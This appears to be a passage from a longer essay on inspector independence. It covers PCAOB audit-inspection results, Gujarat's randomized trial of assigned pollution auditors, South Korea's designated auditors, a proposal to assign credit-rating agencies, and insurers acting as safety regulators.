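The PCAOB inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and the rest at least once every three years. Its most widely used figure is the share of inspected audits with a Part I.A deficiency, meaning the auditor lacked the evidence to support its opinion. *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026) gives the rates for the six largest firms.

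| Firm | 2023 inspections | 2024 inspections | 2025 inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

The first four firms, known as the Big Four, had a combined rate of 8% in 2025. Their rate rose from 12% in 2020 to 26% in 2022 and 2023, then fell to 20% in 2024, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year* (2025). The rate across all inspected firms fell from 38% in 2024 to 23% in 2025, according to Jha's *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025* (2026). Foreign firms outside the global networks still had a rate of 58%.

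These improvements came while the PCAOB was under attack. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished it, but the Senate removed the provision. The SEC forced out the PCAOB's chair, Erica Williams, that July. It has been able to remove board members at will since 2010, when the Supreme Court struck down rules that made them hard to remove. In February 2026 Demetrios Logothetis, a retired EY auditor, became chair, and the SEC replaced all but one of the other members.

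The PCAOB's budget for 2026 is $362.1 million, 9.4% less than the year before, and the levy fell by 18.4%. Newsfile's *SEC Approves 2026 PCAOB Budget and Accounting Support Fee* (2026) quotes the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, as saying that the levy "functions as a tax on public companies and broker-dealers". Penalties fell too. Cornerstone Research's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board PCAOB Enforcement Activity* (2026) counts 28 audit-quality cases completed in 2025 before Williams left and five afterwards. The SEC is now setting up its own enforcement group for auditors, which could make up for some of the decline.

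George Kramer, a lawyer who worked at the PCAOB for 12 years, doubts that the Big Four improved as much as the figures suggest. In *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026), he puts the odds of such a fall by chance at 1 in 14,000, a figure that an AI model calculated and he checked. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the calculation doesn't show whether audits got better or inspections got easier.

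Kramer points out that an audit firm can challenge the PCAOB's draft findings, and can then ask the SEC to review the final ones, all in private. The PCAOB dated its reports on Deloitte and KPMG 21 May 2026, but the one on PwC came three weeks later and the one on EY on 22 July. He suspects that the PCAOB removed some findings after firms objected. EY's rate fell the most, and the PCAOB's chair, his chief of staff and the SEC's chief accountant all used to work at EY. Kramer admits that this is speculation. EY attributes the fall to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff.

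Some of the evidence counts against his suspicion. In 2025, months before the new members arrived, the PCAOB's acting chair announced that preliminary results for the largest firms had improved. BDO, Grant Thornton and small American firms also improved sharply, although they presumably have less political influence than the Big Four. But a general relaxation of the inspections could have helped all of them. Audit regulators worldwide found problems in slightly more of the listed-company audits they inspected in 2025 than in 2024, according to Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems*, so a worldwide improvement can't explain the American one. The PCAOB published a staff report on the results in October 2026, but Logothetis said that it was still working to identify their causes.

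The episode also shows a weakness of pooled funding. No single company or auditor can cut off the PCAOB's money, but the SEC can, and the companies that pay the levy and the audit firms that are inspected can both lobby the SEC. In the PCAOB's *Statement on the Adoption of the 2026 Budget*, a board member argued that if rising deficiency rates had justified a larger budget and staff, falling rates should justify smaller ones. Better audits do need less checking, but such a rule would reward inspectors for finding faults. It would also give officials who wanted to cut the budget a reason to welcome a low rate without asking how the inspectors had arrived at it.

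### What a deficient audit reveals about bias

A deficiency means the auditor did too little work to support its opinion, not necessarily that the opinion was wrong. In one of Deloitte's three deficient audits, the firm relied on a client's own report about customer discounts, which may have been correct, without testing its accuracy. PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Deloitte & Touche LLP* (2026) explains that inspectors often can't tell whether the accounts are wrong, because they see only what the auditor kept and what the company published, and have no direct access to the company's books or managers.

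The PCAOB did not classify the opinion in any of Deloitte's three deficient audits as incorrect. This is somewhat reassuring, but inspectors who can't examine a company's books will miss many errors in its accounts.

The rates don't estimate the quality of a typical audit either. The PCAOB chose 48 of the 64 Deloitte audits because they seemed risky, and only 12 at random. None of the 24 audits it picked at random in 2024 and 2025 had a serious deficiency, but a firm with such deficiencies in 10% of its audits would have about an 8% chance of the same result. The PCAOB also warns against comparing its results across years or firms, because it doesn't always look at the same kinds of audit.

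Inspectors can find broken independence rules more easily than bias. Deloitte reported 110 possible breaches to them over 12 months, affecting about 3% of its listed-company audits. In 21 cases a member of the audit team was involved in an investment in the client. Deloitte and the other auditors concerned concluded that none of the breaches had impaired their objectivity, but they were judging themselves, and an unconsciously lenient auditor would have reached the same conclusion. An auditor could also follow every rule about investments and fees and still want to keep the client happy.

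Differences between firms can't be used to measure the effect of the payment system, because companies hire and pay all six in the same way. BDO's deficiency rate fell from 86% to 34% in two years without any change in who hired or paid it. Training, staffing and the prospect of inspection can evidently have a large effect on how carefully auditors work, whoever pays them. But careful auditors can still be biased if they collect plenty of evidence and then accept the most flattering reading of it.

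Inspectors with access to the companies' books could check for this by examining a random sample of audits and recording whether each error raised or lowered profits. If 70 out of 100 errors had raised profits, chance would be a very unlikely explanation. But managers have more reason to correct mistakes that make them look bad, so even an unbiased auditor who missed errors at random might leave more flattering ones than unflattering ones. The PCAOB seems to be moving away from this kind of inspection. Vien reports in *PCAOB approves modernized inspections* that Logothetis plans to look less at individual audit files and more at each firm's system of quality control.

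To isolate the effect of letting companies choose their auditors, researchers would also have to compare the errors left by chosen auditors with those left by assigned ones. The South Korean state, for example, assigns auditors to some companies.

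## Auditors assigned by a third party and paid from a pool

The best evidence on assigned auditors comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, because a laboratory can check whether a pollution auditor told the truth by repeating the test at the same chimney a few days later. Company accounts can seldom be checked this way. In *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) took the choice of auditor away from about half the plants in a trial and measured how audits and pollution changed.

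### Audits that cost less than the tests

Since 1996, Gujarat's High Court has required the plants most likely to pollute to submit a yearly environmental audit. Before the experiment, each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The auditor was supposed to visit in three seasons, measure the pollutants in the wastewater and chimney smoke, and report to the plant and to the regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

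The scheme had safeguards on paper. The board recertified audit teams every two years and could strike off any that lied. No team could audit more than 15 plants a year, and no audit firm could serve the same plant for more than three years in a row.

Plants reported paying an average of 24,000 rupees for an audit, about $480 at the time. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the trial, cost the auditor about 40,000 rupees, so many auditors can't have been taking all the samples. Regulators, auditors and plants all told the researchers that the audits were unreliable.

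Duflo and colleagues hired engineering colleges to repeat the tests. Auditors chosen by the plants reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but the colleges found that 59% did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings lay between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the colleges' readings. The auditors also reported fewer very clean plants than the colleges found, perhaps because it was cheaper to write down a figure just under the limit than to take a measurement. All this happened despite a three-year limit on how long an auditor could serve a plant, which suggests that rotation alone may not solve the problem.

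### What happened when plants lost the choice

The trial covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities. Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned 233 of them to new rules for 2009 and 2010 and left the other 240 under the old ones.

The researchers assigned each of the 233 plants an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the assignment. They paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the tests and leave a small profit. The engineering colleges rechecked a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning the plant. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on their accuracy. The half whose readings best matched the colleges' got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter got 40,000 and the least accurate quarter got 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

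The table covers all the air and water pollutants in the main comparison, using data from the last season of the second year. The figures for assigned auditors are sums of the study's estimates.

| | Readings auditors reported as within the limit | Readings within the limit on back-check | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plants that chose their auditor | 85% | 56% | 29 points |
| Plants with an assigned auditor | 67% | 62% | 5 points |

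False reports of compliance therefore fell by about 80%, but assigned auditors still reported suspiciously many particle readings just under the limit (39%, against 14% in back-checks).

Some audit firms, nine in the first year and 15 in the second, worked under both sets of rules at once. They reported more violations at the plants the researchers had assigned to them than at the plants that had hired them, so the improvement can't have come only from more honest firms joining the new scheme. This difference also suggests that dishonesty in this market depended more on the terms of the job than on the auditor's character. But the dishonesty mostly consisted of inventing numbers, so the trial offers little evidence about auditors who sincerely judge a client too favorably.

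When the researchers measured pollution again about six months after the last audits, it was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants with assigned auditors. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from the economists' own research network, puts the fall at 28%. Most of the fall was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

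The evidence that plants became cleaner is weaker than the evidence that audits became more honest. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the difference in pollution, and capping the top 1% of readings shrinks it to 0.11 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues believe those readings were genuine, because the same plants had long records of violations.

Only the dirtiest plants cut their pollution much, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. The board's enforcement record explains this fairly well, because a plant slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest audit. The board threatened closure or cut off the power in less than 10% of cases where its inspectors found a plant at up to one and a half times the limit, and in more than 70% of cases above ten times the limit.

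A second trial, which tested more frequent government inspections, had less effect. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), a companion report by the same economists, gives preliminary results. Retired officials roughly doubled the number of visits to plants, from two a year to four. The board cited more of these plants for violations, but their pollution did not fall significantly.

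### Four changes at once

The trial can't show how much of the improvement came from changing who paid. For every plant they covered, the new rules combined an assigned auditor, a flat fee from the pool and the risk of a back-check, and then added the bonus. With only 473 plants, the trial was too small to give a useful answer about each part separately.

In the kettle example's terms, assignment reduces q, the risk of losing the client after a fail, and back-checks raise p, the chance of discovery. A fee that covers the work lets the auditor do an honest audit without losing money, and the prospect of more such fees gives the auditor something to lose (L).

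Duflo and colleagues think each part would have been much weaker alone. If the pool paid auditors but plants still chose them, plants would keep looking for lenient ones. If auditors were assigned but nobody checked their work, a plant could bribe whichever auditor it got. If auditors were back-checked but not assigned, they would still have a reason to build a reputation for leniency. These arguments are good, but they come from economic theory.

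The researchers have some direct evidence on the effect of the bonus. The pollution that assigned auditors reported had been drifting down during the first year, then jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation, relative to the other plants, just as the bonus began. The researchers did not assign the bonus at random, so something else that changed at the same time could explain the jump. Back-checks may also matter by themselves. At plants under the old rules, auditors who had recently had another client back-checked reported more accurately, apparently because they realised it could happen to them again.

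The bonus probably wasn't large enough to explain all of the improvement in reporting. The researchers estimated that doing the tests properly added about 26,000 rupees to the cost of an audit, but the most accurate auditors earned only 17,500 more than the least accurate. An auditor who cared only about that year's money would have invented the readings and accepted the lower rate. Reporting had also improved in the first year, before there was any bonus. The auditors may have feared that the board would strike them off or leave them out of the next round.

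Unusually, the researchers raised the money for the pool and the plants paid nothing into it, so the trial did not test whether firms will tolerate a levy or lobby to reduce it. The trial also ran for only two years. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300.

The old system was also so bad that almost any serious reform might have improved it. In a market where most inspectors carry out the tests but slant a few judgements, there is less false reporting to remove.

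### Gujarat's own version

The board's leaders approved the reform in 2012, but they needed the High Court's permission because the court had created the scheme. The new rules took effect in January 2015. According to J-PAL, software began assigning auditors at random that March, so neither officials nor auditors could influence who inspected which plant. Plants now paid a fixed price for the audit.

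The announcement, J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution*, promised that someone would double-check the auditors' work. *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), by 3ie, which had helped to fund the trial, reports that this still wasn't happening on site. The board's officials were reviewing the audit reports instead of sending academics to repeat the tests. No official gave a reason, but 3ie suggests that the board may have lacked money or staff, or that existing auditors may have resisted.

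Gujarat thus adopted assignment and set fees without the independent back-checks, a combination that the trial did not test. An official reading a report can notice a missing page or an odd pattern, but can't tell whether a reading of 140 was measured or invented. The economists' argument about bribes suggests that Gujarat may have lost some of the improvement.

Two other states, Odisha and Andhra Pradesh, considered the scheme but did not change their systems. Neither had third-party audits to reform. In August 2025, India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued national rules, the Environment Audit Rules. Rule 13 requires random assignment, but under another rule an auditor's duties include audits "upon assignment by the project proponent", the firm behind the project. The rules do not explain how to reconcile the two, and they leave fees to later guidelines.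 If an official's report contradicts an auditor's, the official's prevails, which guards against dishonest auditors but also lets a dishonest official override an honest audit. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025*, a legal commentary, warns that gaps in authority and transparency could undermine the auditors' credibility.

The scheme has barely started. The National Productivity Council's *About Environment Audit Designated Agency* says that the ministry chose the council, a government body, in March 2026 to run the scheme for five years. At the end of May, the council was still saying that application forms for auditors would be available soon.

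### South Korea's designated auditors

South Korea's financial regulator has long chosen the auditors of some companies, but the companies still pay them. This comes closer than the Gujarat experiment to testing the effect of assignment separately from that of payment.

Until the 2018 reform, the regulator mostly designated auditors for companies it had some reason to worry about. *Does auditor designation by the regulatory authority improve audit quality?* (Kim and Yi, 2009) describes them as having strong incentives or great potential to manipulate their profits. Such a company had to replace its auditor with the regulator's choice and keep the new one, typically for one to three years.

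Kim and Yi compared these companies' discretionary accruals, the adjustments to profit that a statistical model can't explain, with those of companies that chose their own auditors. The accruals were significantly lower at companies with designated auditors. They were also lower than at companies that had changed auditors voluntarily, so a change of auditor alone doesn't explain the result.

The designated companies were the ones the regulator suspected, and they should have had higher accruals, so finding lower ones is more persuasive. But a company that knows the regulator is watching may behave better whoever audits it, and an auditor assigned to a suspect company has been warned what to look for, unlike one assigned to a company chosen at random.

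Other studies reached similar results. *The Effect Of Changes In The Audit Systems On Earnings Management* examined 83 companies going public after designation began to apply to such companies, and found less manipulation of profits than in three comparison groups. Chung's doctoral dissertation, *Selective mandatory auditor rotation and audit quality*, found that after the law passed, accruals fell at companies likely to become targets for designation. Chung attributes this to the limit on how long an auditor could stay, but managers may also have wanted to avoid attracting the regulator's attention.

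*Does Regulator Selection of Auditors Improve Audit Quality?* (Bae, Choi and Kallapur, 2021) found that designated auditors did no better on any of four measures: the size of discretionary accruals in either direction, the hours auditors worked, how often they qualified their opinions, and how often companies just met or beat a target.

The researchers may disagree partly because they counted different things. Kim and Yi looked for adjustments that raise profits, while Bae and colleagues also counted those that lower them. Suppose freely chosen auditors let two companies overstate their profits by $3 million each, and designated auditors push two similar companies into understating theirs by $3 million each. The average adjustment is $6 million lower with designated auditors, but the accounts are no more accurate. A nervous designated auditor might well err toward understatement, since people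 are more likely to sue over profits that vanish than over profits that turn out better than expected.

This doesn't explain the result for audit hours, which suggests that designated auditors weren't working harder. The Korean evidence as a whole supports the view that assignment makes auditors less willing to accept flattering figures. It gives much less support to the view that assignment makes them better at their work.

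The reform followed a huge accounting fraud at Daewoo Shipbuilding and extended designation well beyond suspect companies. A listed company that has chosen its own auditor for six years in a row must now generally accept the regulator's choice for the next three. The first of these assignments covered accounts for 2020. Most designations now follow a schedule, so comparing designated companies with others should be fairer than it was. The effect of designation is still hard to isolate, because the same reform set minimum audit hours and tightened the checks on companies' internal controls.

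Companies complained most about fees, which rose steeply. In Gujarat the researchers set the fee before they assigned the auditor, but in Korea the company and its designated auditor negotiate it. If an audit costs $300,000 to carry out, competing firms might offer to do it for $320,000, but a firm that the company can't refuse could ask for $500,000. Some of the increase will have paid for the extra work that the minimum hours required, and some fees had probably been too low before. Companies also complained that new auditors didn't understand their business and reopened questions that the previous auditor had settled, though reopening such questions is one reason to have a new auditor.

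Business groups asked for a longer period of free choice or a shorter designated one. The regulator kept the six-and-three rule in 2023, then announced in 2024 that companies with outstanding audit governance could earn an exemption. The exemption rewards companies for strengthening their audit committees, but it also gives them something to lobby for.

### The plan to assign credit raters

The United States came close to assigning rating agencies to issuers after the financial crisis. In May 2010 the Senate voted 64 to 35 for an amendment by Senator Al Franken. Under the amendment, a board overseen by the SEC and made up mostly of investors' representatives would have chosen which agency gave each new mortgage security or similar product its first rating, and the issuer would still have paid. The board could have drawn lots, taken the agencies in turn or given more work to those with better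 records, but it could not have considered which agency the issuer preferred.

Rating agencies and other critics objected that an agency sure of its share of the work would have less reason to do it well. The board could address this by rewarding accuracy, if it could measure accuracy soon enough. The colleges could check pollution readings within about ten days. But it can take years to find out that a mortgage security's rating was wrong, so the board might have spent most of a decade rewarding the wrong agencies.

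Critics also feared that investors would treat an assigned rating as the government's own opinion and stop questioning it. Issuers could still have bought more ratings and advertised the best one. That would have weakened the plan, but investors would always have had one rating that the issuer had not picked.

Fewer people noticed a problem with the board's membership. Some investors, such as life insurers, can gain from generous ratings, so an investor majority could favor lenient agencies even if it kept out the issuers' influence. A board of insurers might have chosen rather different agencies from a board of pension funds.

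When the House and Senate merged their bills, they replaced the amendment with section 939F of the Dodd-Frank Act. It required the SEC to study the matter for up to two years and then to create an assignment system if it judged one necessary or appropriate for investors or the public. The SEC's staff reported in December 2012 and recommended a round table, which the SEC held in May 2013. The SEC never created the system. Congress had not required it to, and the rating agencies had more reason to keep lobbying than did the scattered investors who might have benefited.

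### Idle inspectors, wrong inspectors and captured pools

With q near zero, an assigned inspector has little to fear from the client, but may also have little to gain from good work, because a lottery assigns clients regardless of how careful the inspector is. A bonus tied to back-checks has the best evidence of any remedy, from the jump in Gujarat's second year. Giving accurate inspectors more assignments should work similarly, but neither Gujarat nor Korea has tested it. Both remedies work only if someone can establish the truth soon afterwards. Otherwise, a pool can still remove the inspector's reason to flatter the client, but rewarding accuracy will be difficult.

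A lottery can also assign an auditor who lacks the right expertise. This hardly mattered in Gujarat, where all the auditors had to meet the same technical requirements and measured the same few pollutants. But if only three of ten audit firms understand insurance companies, a plain lottery will assign an insurer an unqualified firm 70% of the time. Drawing only from the qualified three would prevent this, though a firm that knows it is one of three may already be on friendly terms with the insurer. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where it takes time to learn a client's books. Korea's three-year assignments are consistent with this suggestion, but the studies above don't show whether three years work better than one.

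The most serious danger is that auditors will try to please whoever runs the pool. Under Gujarat's old rules, an auditor who offended one plant stood to lose about 24,000 rupees a year. An auditor assigned 15 plants from the pool at 45,000 rupees each would depend on the pool's manager for 675,000 rupees. If a minister wanted a factory left alone and could influence the assignments, the auditor would be under more pressure than under the old rules. The common fund that Koivula and Tlaie propose for AI assessors would face the same problem.

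Assigning inspectors by software removes one opportunity for this if outsiders can check the draw. Officials still decide who may enter the pool, how much inspectors earn and what happens to those who report violations. In the trial, the economists made the assignments themselves and had no stake in any factory. The trial therefore shows that a well-run pool can work, but it did not test whether a government would run one well.

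Back-checks also protect against a captured pool if the people who do them answer to somebody else. The colleges that did the back-checks in Gujarat belonged to a separate class of auditor that never audited the plants in the trial, so they had no clients there to protect. But Duflo and colleagues warn that over a longer period the colleges might have begun to collude with the auditors they were checking.

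## Insurers as inspectors

An insurer that inspects a boiler has its own money at stake. If the boiler explodes, the insurer has to pay, up to the policy limit, even if nobody can show that its engineer was careless. The laboratory in the kettle example lost money for falsely passing a product only if somebody found out and blamed it. The insured firm still chooses the insurer and pays for the inspection through its premium, but an insurer that is too lenient with its customers will eventually have to pay more in claims.

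Ben-Shahar and Logue (2012) argue in *Outsourcing Regulation* that this makes insurers good safety regulators, and in some fields better ones than government agencies, which don't pay for the damage when they misjudge a risk.

### How an insurer can make a customer more careful

An insurer can first influence a firm during underwriting, when it decides whether to offer cover and at what price. The applicant fills in a long questionnaire, and the insurer may send someone to survey the site. Checking every answer would be expensive, so many insurers accept the answers and investigate only the customers who later make a claim. If a check costs $5,000 and 20 of 1,000 customers claim, the insurer spends $100,000 instead of $5 million. A customer who lied about something important can lose the cover. In a condensed version of their article for the Cato Institute, Ben-Shahar and Logue call this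 a cheap way to get honest answers. But the insurer discovers the lie only after an accident, which doesn't help anyone the accident has hurt.

Insurers also give discounts for precautions. American car insurers often take 20% off the premium for a hidden transmitter that helps the police find a stolen car. Insurers can also raise a customer's premium after claims, which is called experience rating. Ben-Shahar and Logue cite evidence that experience rating has made workplaces safer, especially at larger firms. The larger effect at these firms makes sense, because a factory with 5,000 workers has enough injuries each year to show whether it is careful, while a shop with five may go a decade without one.

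A policy can make cover conditional on following a safety code, and the insurer can send people to check. Pollution insurers, for example, have engineers examine how a landfill is built and tell the owner what to change. How hard an insurer tries depends on how much it could lose. Industry insiders told Trout (2025), author of *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, that policies with limits above roughly $100 million get a disproportionate share of insurers' attention. (Trout works for a company that insures AI risks, though it did not fund the research.)

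An insurer's harshest penalty is to refuse cover. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a think-tank paper, describes how American and European sanctions cut off liability insurance for tankers carrying Iranian oil in 2012. Nearly all major oil ports required the insurance, so shipowners stopped taking the cargo and Iran's exports plummeted. Although governments cut off the insurance for political reasons, the case shows how powerful a refusal can be when third parties require insurance. But an insurer that withdraws from a whole field, as many American insurers are preparing to do with AI, gives up its means of making customers safer.

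### What a policy limit does to the incentive

Suppose a firm has a 1% chance each year of causing an accident that would do $100 billion of damage. An inspection costing $5 million would cut the chance to 0.5%. The firm's liability policy pays at most $1 billion.

Without the inspection, the insurer expects to pay 1% of $1 billion, or $10 million a year. The inspection lowers that to $5 million, but the saving only covers the inspection's $5 million cost, so the insurer has no financial reason to inspect. The inspection would also reduce the expected damage to society from $1 billion a year to $500 million, a benefit 100 times its cost.

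The insurer would have even less reason to pay for a better inspection. If a $20 million inspection cut the chance of an accident to 0.25%, the extra $15 million would save society another $250 million a year but save the insurer only $2.5 million. An insurer would rather spend its money preventing ordinary injuries, where every claim falls below the limit. A $5 million programme that prevented $8 million of those claims would earn it a $3 million profit.

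If the firm is worth $20 billion and would lose everything in the accident, the $5 million inspection saves its owners an average of $100 million a year, so they should want it whatever their insurer thinks. The insurer may still be useful if the owners are overconfident, because the premium charges them for a risk they would rather ignore. But the insurer pays only $1 billion of the damage and the firm $20 billion. The other $79 billion falls on the victims or the taxpayer, so neither the firm nor the insurer saves that money by preventing the accident.

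These figures are based on an insurer that cares only about average losses. An insurer has more reason to be careful if a $1 billion claim would bankrupt it, and Trout notes that insurers also fear their regulators, who step in as capital runs low. Raising the limit to $10 billion would also help, because the inspection would then save the insurer $50 million a year. However, few insurers could pay a claim that large, and the firm would have less to fear from an accident.

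### Boilers and mills

Boiler inspection came before boiler insurance. After a disastrous explosion in 1854, steam users in Manchester formed an association that inspected boilers but did not insure them. In 1859 an English company became the first to add insurance to inspection. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company brought the combination to the United States in 1866, the year Baden's businessmen founded their society in Mannheim. According to a company history published by Munich Re, which now owns the company, the founders saw insurance as an incentive to inspect and a guarantee that the inspection was good.

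Fitch described the business about fifty years later in *Some Distinctive Features of Steam Boiler Underwriting*. Insurers spent about half of their premium income on inspection. In the ten years to 1915, inspectors found 1,685,920 defects, of which 184,240 were dangerous. In 1915 alone, they found 1,489 overloaded safety valves and 40 boilers with no pressure gauge.

These numbers are impressive, but they measure defects found, not explosions prevented. Fitch asserts, without giving figures, that inspection reduced insurers' losses as a share of premiums. He adds that locomotive boilers were mostly uninsured and had an exceptionally bad record. A few years before he wrote, a federal commission began requiring that it approve their design, construction and inspection, and the number of explosions fell noticeably. If this requirement caused the fall, a government could also get good results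 from inspecting boilers.

Boiler insurers inspected carefully partly because their customers wanted them to. A factory owner would much rather prevent an explosion than be compensated for part of the damage, and the companies were largely selling engineering services with some insurance attached. The insurers' own potential losses can't fully explain their care. Until shortly before Fitch wrote, policies usually covered about $5,000 per boiler, so an insurer would have had little to lose from many of the worst accidents. An explosion in Brockton, Massachusetts, in 1905 killed 58 people and destroyed about $250,000 of property.

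Zachariah Allen, a Rhode Island textile manufacturer, had made his mill safer from fire, but his insurer refused to lower his premium. In 1835 he and other mill owners founded the first factory mutual, an insurance company owned by its policyholders. The factory mutuals that followed sent inspectors to members' mills and promoted precautions such as automatic sprinklers. When losses were low, members got part of their premiums back.

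A mutual has little reason to rate a careless member too favorably, because the other members would have to pay for that member's fire. Trout reports broad agreement among scholars that mutuals prevent losses better than insurers owned by outside investors, and says that nearly all the best-known successes of insurers as regulators involve mutuals. Some of this success must come from turning away bad risks. If a mutual accepts the safest 50 of a town's 100 mills, its members will have fewer fires than the town average even if its inspections prevent none, and the rejected mills will burn as often as before.

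Boilers and mills also suited insurers because the policies mainly covered the owner's own property, at least at first, so the owner and the insurer both wanted to avoid the same losses. Preventing boiler explosions protected people nearby as well. Where the harm falls mostly on outsiders, insurers may not protect them so well.

### Cyber insurance

Cyber insurance covers losses such as stolen data and ransom demands. Insurers track its results with the loss ratio, the share of premium income paid out in claims. In 2017 two large attacks, WannaCry and NotPetya, caused insured losses of about $60 million and $3 billion, yet the industry's loss ratio was only 32.4%. Trout considers 40% to 60% normal, so insurers were, if anything, charging too much. The ratio rose sharply in 2020 and 2021, which Trout attributes to the pandemic, when employees worked from home on less secure systems. Insurers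 quickly raised prices, and both loss ratios and premiums have since returned to their earlier levels.

Trout concludes that insurers have priced cyber risk fairly well overall. But a low loss ratio doesn't mean insurers made anyone's computers safer. An insurer that collects $100 million in premiums and pays out $32 million in claims may have picked careful customers or taught them to be careful, but it may also have charged high prices and excluded the worst disasters. Trout acknowledges that insurers relied on extensive exclusions and low limits for catastrophes, and that good pricing across the market is weak evidence that each customer's premium matched its risk.

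CSIS reports that the cyber insurance market took about 20 years to mature and never developed a system for verifying customers' security, which would have let insurers reduce the risk as well as price it. *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) uses this market as a warning against relying on insurers to make a new technology safe. Trout cites Schwarcz and Wolff's finding that after a breach, insurers often supply lawyers who keep damning information hidden to protect the customer from lawsuits. This reduces what the insurer has to pay, but it stops other firms from learning from the breach. A boiler insurer could also have hidden its findings, but the cheapest way to avoid a claim was to have the boiler repaired before it exploded.

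Ransom payments also help hackers attack more victims, which increases the demand for insurance, as Avraham and Porat (2023) point out in *The Dark Side of Insurance*. An insurer that pays a $1 million ransom to save its customer $5 million may be acting sensibly, but the payment makes the next attack more likely for everyone.

Insurers have had some good influence. Tech Policy Press credits their caution in the 2010s with making multi-factor authentication (requiring more than a password to log in) standard. CSIS also says that insurers' requirements shaped how companies protected themselves. That is hard to reconcile with its complaint about verification, unless insurers were better at demanding precautions than at checking them. Other pressures, including the attacks themselves, were pushing companies the same way, so it is hard to know how much credit insurers deserve.

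Cyber risk is also harder to inspect. Hackers, unlike cracks in a boiler, adapt to the defences against them, so last year's claims quickly become a poor guide to next year's. One flaw in a popular program can also hit thousands of customers on the same day. This gives insurers a reason to limit their cover, which leaves them with less at stake.

### Preventing harm or limiting the damage

In 2022 the legal scholars Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz argued that enthusiasts credit insurers with solving a problem that insurance itself creates. Suppose a group of uninsured factories has ten accidents a year. Once they are insured, the owners take less care and the number rises to 14. The insurers then inspect the factories and charge careless owners more, which brings it down to 11. The insurers have prevented three accidents a year, but there is still one more than there was without insurance.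 Abraham and Schwarcz think that most of what insurers do is limit the extra risk that insurance creates.

Much of the case on the other side rests on examples of what insurers do. Baker and Swedloff, in *Regulation by Liability Insurance*, identify seven kinds of regulatory activity, ranging from pricing to research and dealings with public officials. Ben-Shahar and Logue describe many similar ones, such as the crash tests that car insurers fund. These examples are good evidence that insurers have the tools to improve safety, but showing that insurance reduced accidents requires a comparison with what would have happened without it.

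Underground fuel tanks provide one of the better comparisons. In 2011 Haitao Yin, Howard Kunreuther and Matthew White studied leaks before and after a state closed its government clean-up fund and tank owners had to buy private insurance. The change reduced costly leaks by more than 20%. Private insurers charged more for riskier tanks, so owners had a reason to replace them. This supports pricing each risk separately, but it doesn't refute Abraham and Schwarcz, because owners had cover under both systems, and private insurance may have created less carelessness than the government fund did.

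Insurance is more likely to reduce accidents if the firm would have little to lose without it. Like the kettle laboratory, a haulage company worth $1 million can't lose more than that, even if it could do $10 million of damage. If the law requires it to carry $10 million of cover, its premium will reflect the whole risk. Trout cites Judson Boomhower's research on oil and gas drilling, which found that an insurance requirement can improve outcomes in such cases. The government has to impose the requirement because the company saves money by staying uninsured.

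Liability insurance has a weakness even when everyone must buy it, because the insurer wants to reduce successful claims against its customer and can do so without preventing harm. Shauhin Talesh's study of insurance against discrimination claims found that insurers concentrated on teaching employers how to avoid being sued, and did less to promote fair treatment at work. Trout therefore favours liability rules that don't require the victim to prove fault, since they leave fewer ways to win on legal arguments and so give the insurer more reason to prevent the accident.

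### Insuring a company's accounts

Soon after Enron collapsed, the accounting professor Joshua Ronen proposed that insurers should hire company auditors. Under his plan, a company would ask insurers to cover the losses its shareholders would suffer if its accounts turned out to be false. An insurer would examine the company, then quote a maximum amount of cover and a premium. Shareholders would vote on how much cover to buy, and the company would publish the cover and the premium. The insurer would then choose and pay the auditor. The company would get the cover on the agreed terms only if the auditor gave a clean opinion.

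Investors would learn from the premium how risky insurers consider a company's accounts, which an ordinary clean opinion doesn't show. If one company pays $2 million for $500 million of cover and a similar one pays $10 million for the same cover, the insurers evidently think the second company's accounts are riskier. Auditors would also have a stronger incentive to find fraud, because they would answer to an insurer that would dismiss them for missing it, rather than to managers who might dismiss them for finding it. The insurer would select and pay the auditor, although shareholders would still bear the cost through the premium.

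An auditor working for an insurer might be too cautious, like a nervous designated auditor in South Korea, and understate profits to avoid claims. Shareholders who sell for too little as a result also lose money. Insurers could reduce this problem by covering losses from understated and overstated profits equally, but they would then have more losses to pay for.

No country adopted the plan as its normal way of auditing companies, most likely because those who would have had to start the change had little to gain. A company's managers would have had to give up influence over their auditor and add an insurance premium to the company's costs. An honest company might have bought the insurance to impress investors, but investors had no reason to be suspicious of a company without it when few companies had it. Four months after Ronen described his plan in the *New York Times*, the Sarbanes-Oxley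 Act gave audit committees the power to hire auditors, and insurers could no longer take over that power unless Congress changed the law again.

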